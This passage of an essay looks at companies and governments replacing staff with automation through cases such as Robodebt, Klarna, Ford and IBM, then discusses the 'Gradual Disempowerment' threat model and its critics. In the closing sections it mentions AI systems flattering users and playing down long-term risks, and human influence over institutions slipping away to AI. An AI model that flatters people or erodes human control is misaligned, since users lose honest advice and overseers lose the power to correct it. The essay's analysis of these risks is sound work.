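Replacing people has turned a metric into the goal if the metric drove the decision and then improved while the original goal suffered. If the metric also got worse, the employer made a mistake it could see on its dashboard. If the original goal didn't suffer, the replacement may have been a good idea.

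#### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme meets all three conditions, although it used simple income averaging, not AI. From 2015, the government used annual tax records to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, so officials divided a person's annual earnings evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what they had reported.

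Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$500 each, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

Officials had previously checked such discrepancies, for example by asking employers for pay records. The scheme left the accused person to prove that she owed nothing. This saved a great deal of labour, and the government counted on recovered debts to improve its budget. It went from contacting about 20,000 people a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

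The goal was to pay people the right amount, but the metric improved largely because the scheme demanded money from people who didn't owe it. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$721 million, and the savings eventually disappeared. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt fits this mechanism less well in one respect, because people who noticed the problem were still there. Keeping people who can recognise a bad metric doesn't help if their superiors are unwilling to listen. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the department was taking money from people wrongly, and government lawyers had questioned the averaging before the scheme began.

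#### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service roles after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologised, and accepted that the roles had not been redundant.

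Call volume clearly influenced the decision, but the two sides dispute whether it fell. If the union was right, the bank misjudged its workload, which is an ordinary mistake. Long queues would have appeared in the bank's own figures, so nobody would have had to look for a goal that the metric left out. The problem was also discovered within weeks because the staff had a union that could contest the bank's account.

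#### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

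On the chief executive's account, Klarna's case meets all three conditions. But Klarna's original announcement said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and the company has published no detailed measurement of the decline. It also kept the assistant, which it said was doing the work of 853 agents by late 2025. Klarna may therefore have gone slightly too far with a change that was mostly right, as in the recommendation example, where the best point lies between doing nothing and optimising fully.

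#### Ford

Ford is a less clear case of replacing people with AI than news reports in mid-2026 made it look. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, wrote that Ford had fired many engineers in favour of AI, and IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* described hundreds of "sacked" experts. But Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says Ford brought in about 350 experienced engineers over three years, some of them from suppliers. IBTimes UK also says Ford "hired, promoted or rehired" them, so some had never worked at Ford before and others had never left. Ford has not said that it dismissed all 350 because of AI.

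Ford's executives admitted to relying too much on automated quality systems. Charles Poon, the vice-president responsible for hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly expected AI to produce good cars once it had the design requirements. Many veterans had left before Ford recorded what they knew, so the AI systems were poor at finding problems early. The engineers now lead compulsory design reviews, train younger colleagues and help retrain the AI.

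This supports the argument about tacit knowledge, but it isn't a clear case of Goodharting, because none of the reports identifies a metric that improved while quality fell. Ford had costly recalls affecting nearly 20 million vehicles in recent years, which no car company could overlook. The case looks more like an ordinary mistake about what the technology could do.

It is also hard to tell how much of Ford's recovery came from rehiring engineers. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ford then took first place in J.D. Power's quality ranking for the first time in 16 years. IBTimes UK reports an improvement of 41 problems per 100 vehicles and specifies that Ford led the mainstream brands. But over the same period, Ford also created a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 AI-powered tests. The ranking covers owners'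 early experience of new cars, so it can't show whether the improvement will last.

| Case | Metric drove the decision | Metric improved | Goal suffered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes, budget savings | Yes, until the repayments | Yes | Goodharting, without AI |
| Commonwealth Bank | Yes, call volume | Disputed | Probably | More likely a mistake |
| Klarna | Yes, cost, says its chief executive | Yes, on its own figures | Yes, says its chief executive | Probably mild Goodharting |
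| Ford | Unclear | No evidence | Yes | More likely a mistake |

Four well-known cases can't show how common either problem is. Journalists write about a replacement when it ends in a reversal or a scandal, so the list leaves out successes, as well as cases where a metric has become the goal and nobody has noticed. If the mechanism works as critics fear, the worst examples are organisations that still call their cuts a success.

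### What the rehiring surveys can show

Surveys seem to avoid this selection, and several have found that employers often reconsider cuts linked to AI. In one by Robert Half, an American recruitment company, 32% of about 2,000 US hiring managers reported rehiring after such cuts. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, announced in 2025 that 55% of businesses that had made people redundant because of AI admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies.

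Only 39% of the business leaders in Orgvue's survey said they had made such redundancies, so those who admitted that some of the decisions were wrong make up about 21% of everyone surveyed. Admitting this doesn't mean that they regret the whole programme, let alone that they have hired anyone back.

Rehiring is also ambiguous. A company may bring back the same people to do the same work because the AI failed, or it may hire different people to supervise the AI. It may also have blamed AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, then hired again when business improved. A manager who fills in a questionnaire may not know which of these happened, and two managers at one large company may both report the same episode.

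The sponsors also have an interest in the answer. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and Orgvue gains if executives decide they need to plan cuts more carefully. SHL, which has published research on the same subject, sells tests for job candidates. The figures may still be accurate, but a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which answer to put in the headline.

Even an accurate rehiring rate would be a poor measure of Goodharting, because employers rehire when they discover a problem and Goodharting tends to hide problems. A low rate could mean that most replacements worked, or that nobody was left to report the failures. A high rate might be reassuring, since it would mean that employers notice their mistakes and can still find people to hire. A better survey would compare customer complaints, error rates and staff turnover after each cut with those at similar employers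 that made no cuts.

### Where automation held up

IBM's AI assistant for human-resources questions, AskHR, appears to be a lasting success. IBM says AskHR resolves 94% of common requests, such as those about leave or pay documents, and passes the rest to people. In 2025 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human-resources staff, but that the company's total employment had grown because it hired more programmers and salespeople.

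These are the company's own figures, and the 94% is a proxy that could mislead, because an employee who gives up may look the same in the data as one who got an answer. But most of these requests have a correct answer that the employee can check. If the assistant gets her leave wrong, she finds out and has good reason to report it. IBM also kept staff for requests the assistant can't handle.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) provide much stronger evidence from a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants were randomly assigned to a first interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Others could choose, and 78% of them chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by recruiters, and they were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the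 job a month later. Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

The last figure counts all applicants, including those who never got an offer, so it doesn't mean that the people hired after AI interviews stayed longer. If 100 applicants in the human group started work and 80 were still there after a month, the AI group would have about 118 starters and 94 still there, which is about 80% in both groups. The result is still impressive, because the firm filled more jobs without any visible fall in retention.

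Retention is stronger evidence than cost per interview, because the AI couldn't improve it just by finishing interviews faster. But a month is short, and retention is weak evidence of how well people treat customers. Recruiters also read or listened to the interviews and decided whom to hire in every group, so the experiment kept human judgment where it might matter most. It therefore supports automating the collection of information more directly than automating the decision, which is almost the reverse of what Meehl's studies suggested about experts and formulas.

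### The same process across a whole society

A firm that cuts unscored work may eventually lose out to competitors if the cuts harm its own long-term interests. In the worked example, the firm that keeps its team pays 10 units for seven scored hours, or about 1.43 per scored hour, while a rival with the AI pays 0.80. If the unscored work brings customers back, the rival will lose them later. But if the work benefits other people, such as neighbours or future workers, the rival keeps its cost advantage, and the firm that kept its team has to copy the rival or close.

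Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such competition could repeat the process across society until people can no longer influence the institutions they depend on. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals each replace people for reasons that make sense locally. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plan by AI systems to seize power.

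The argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. People influence an economy or a government openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also just by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has long gone to labour, and that consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms make coffee for ordinary people because those people have wages to spend on it. This unplanned influence is easy to overlook, since nobody has seen an economy without it.

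Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes from AI companies to states that are funded by oil revenue and so can give their citizens less attention. An AI security service would also remove the officer who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The possibility of that refusal is a benefit that no efficiency measure includes.

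Culture is the third area. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, which has limited how destructive they could become. If AI systems produce and pass on much of a society's culture, an idea could spread even if it ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which a healthy institution might correct a failing one can also spread the damage. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising to promote more replacement. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

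Recovery gets harder with time because people prepare for the jobs they expect to exist. If students think AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to automate accounting. The loss of junior jobs that Catalini and colleagues describe has the same effect within a firm.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, give a simple mathematical model of this feedback. In the model, organisations send more tasks to whichever decision-maker offers the best combination of quality, cost and fit with existing systems. That fit improves as the decision-maker receives more tasks, so it receives still more. The risk from rare failures grows as the tasks accumulate. If each of a million independent actions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is about 63%. The same calculation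 would apply to a million human decisions with that error rate. Shu and Wei propose that AI should never have the authority to take irreversible decisions, control critical resources directly or expand its own powers without outside approval. Their results follow largely from their assumptions about how organisations assign work, and they don't test the results on real organisations.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also discuss compulsory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and better democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people gain more from evading a limit that sacrifices more value. Countries that adopt strict limits may also fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible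 plan for stopping the process.

### Why critics doubt the scenario

Many critics accept that AI could disempower most people but doubt that it would disempower everyone. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that people would still own companies, land and shares after wages disappeared. AI systems could invest for their owners, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The likely result would be an extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people, which would be a disaster for everyone else but would not mean that humanity had lost control.

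The critic also asks why the few people in charge would let it happen. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the leaders of governments and AI companies could ask them for honest advice. A few dozen people should be able to agree to stop competing once they learn that competing would ruin them. The notes include a guess that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want.

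Handing decisions to AI may also improve them. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, as the research on judges and recruiters illustrates. If a trustworthy AI made better decisions, keeping people in charge for its own sake could be a serious error. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that an AI can follow each instruction faithfully while the incentives around it drift away from what people need. The disagreement is partly about what "trustworthy" means. An assistant that obeys a manager's order to maximise this quarter's savings is trustworthy in a narrow sense but may still worsen the organisation's Goodharting.

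Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out how people would react. In Jedlička's reading, it includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have organised, changed their minds and fought over new technologies before. Jedlička expects such conflict to redirect AI's development, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive, because people act on what they think is coming as well as on what has happened. The union at Commonwealth Bank and California's new law are small examples of resistance. Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would always succeed or make the outcome peaceful, though, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways people might intervene.

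The critic in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also argues that it may make sense to work first on dangers that would leave no time to respond, since people will have years to study a gradual problem and more powerful AI to help them. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* lists this kind of delegation to future AI as one of the ways researchers avoid the problem. The critic concedes part of this when describing how gradual disempowerment could happen. Users might come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and companies would sell what users wanted. Honest advice would still be available, but most people would choose to ignore it.

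Waiting works only if people can still see the problem and reverse it. Ford could see its recalls and could still hire experienced engineers. A society that had stopped training such people a generation earlier would have to start again with students and find someone to teach them.
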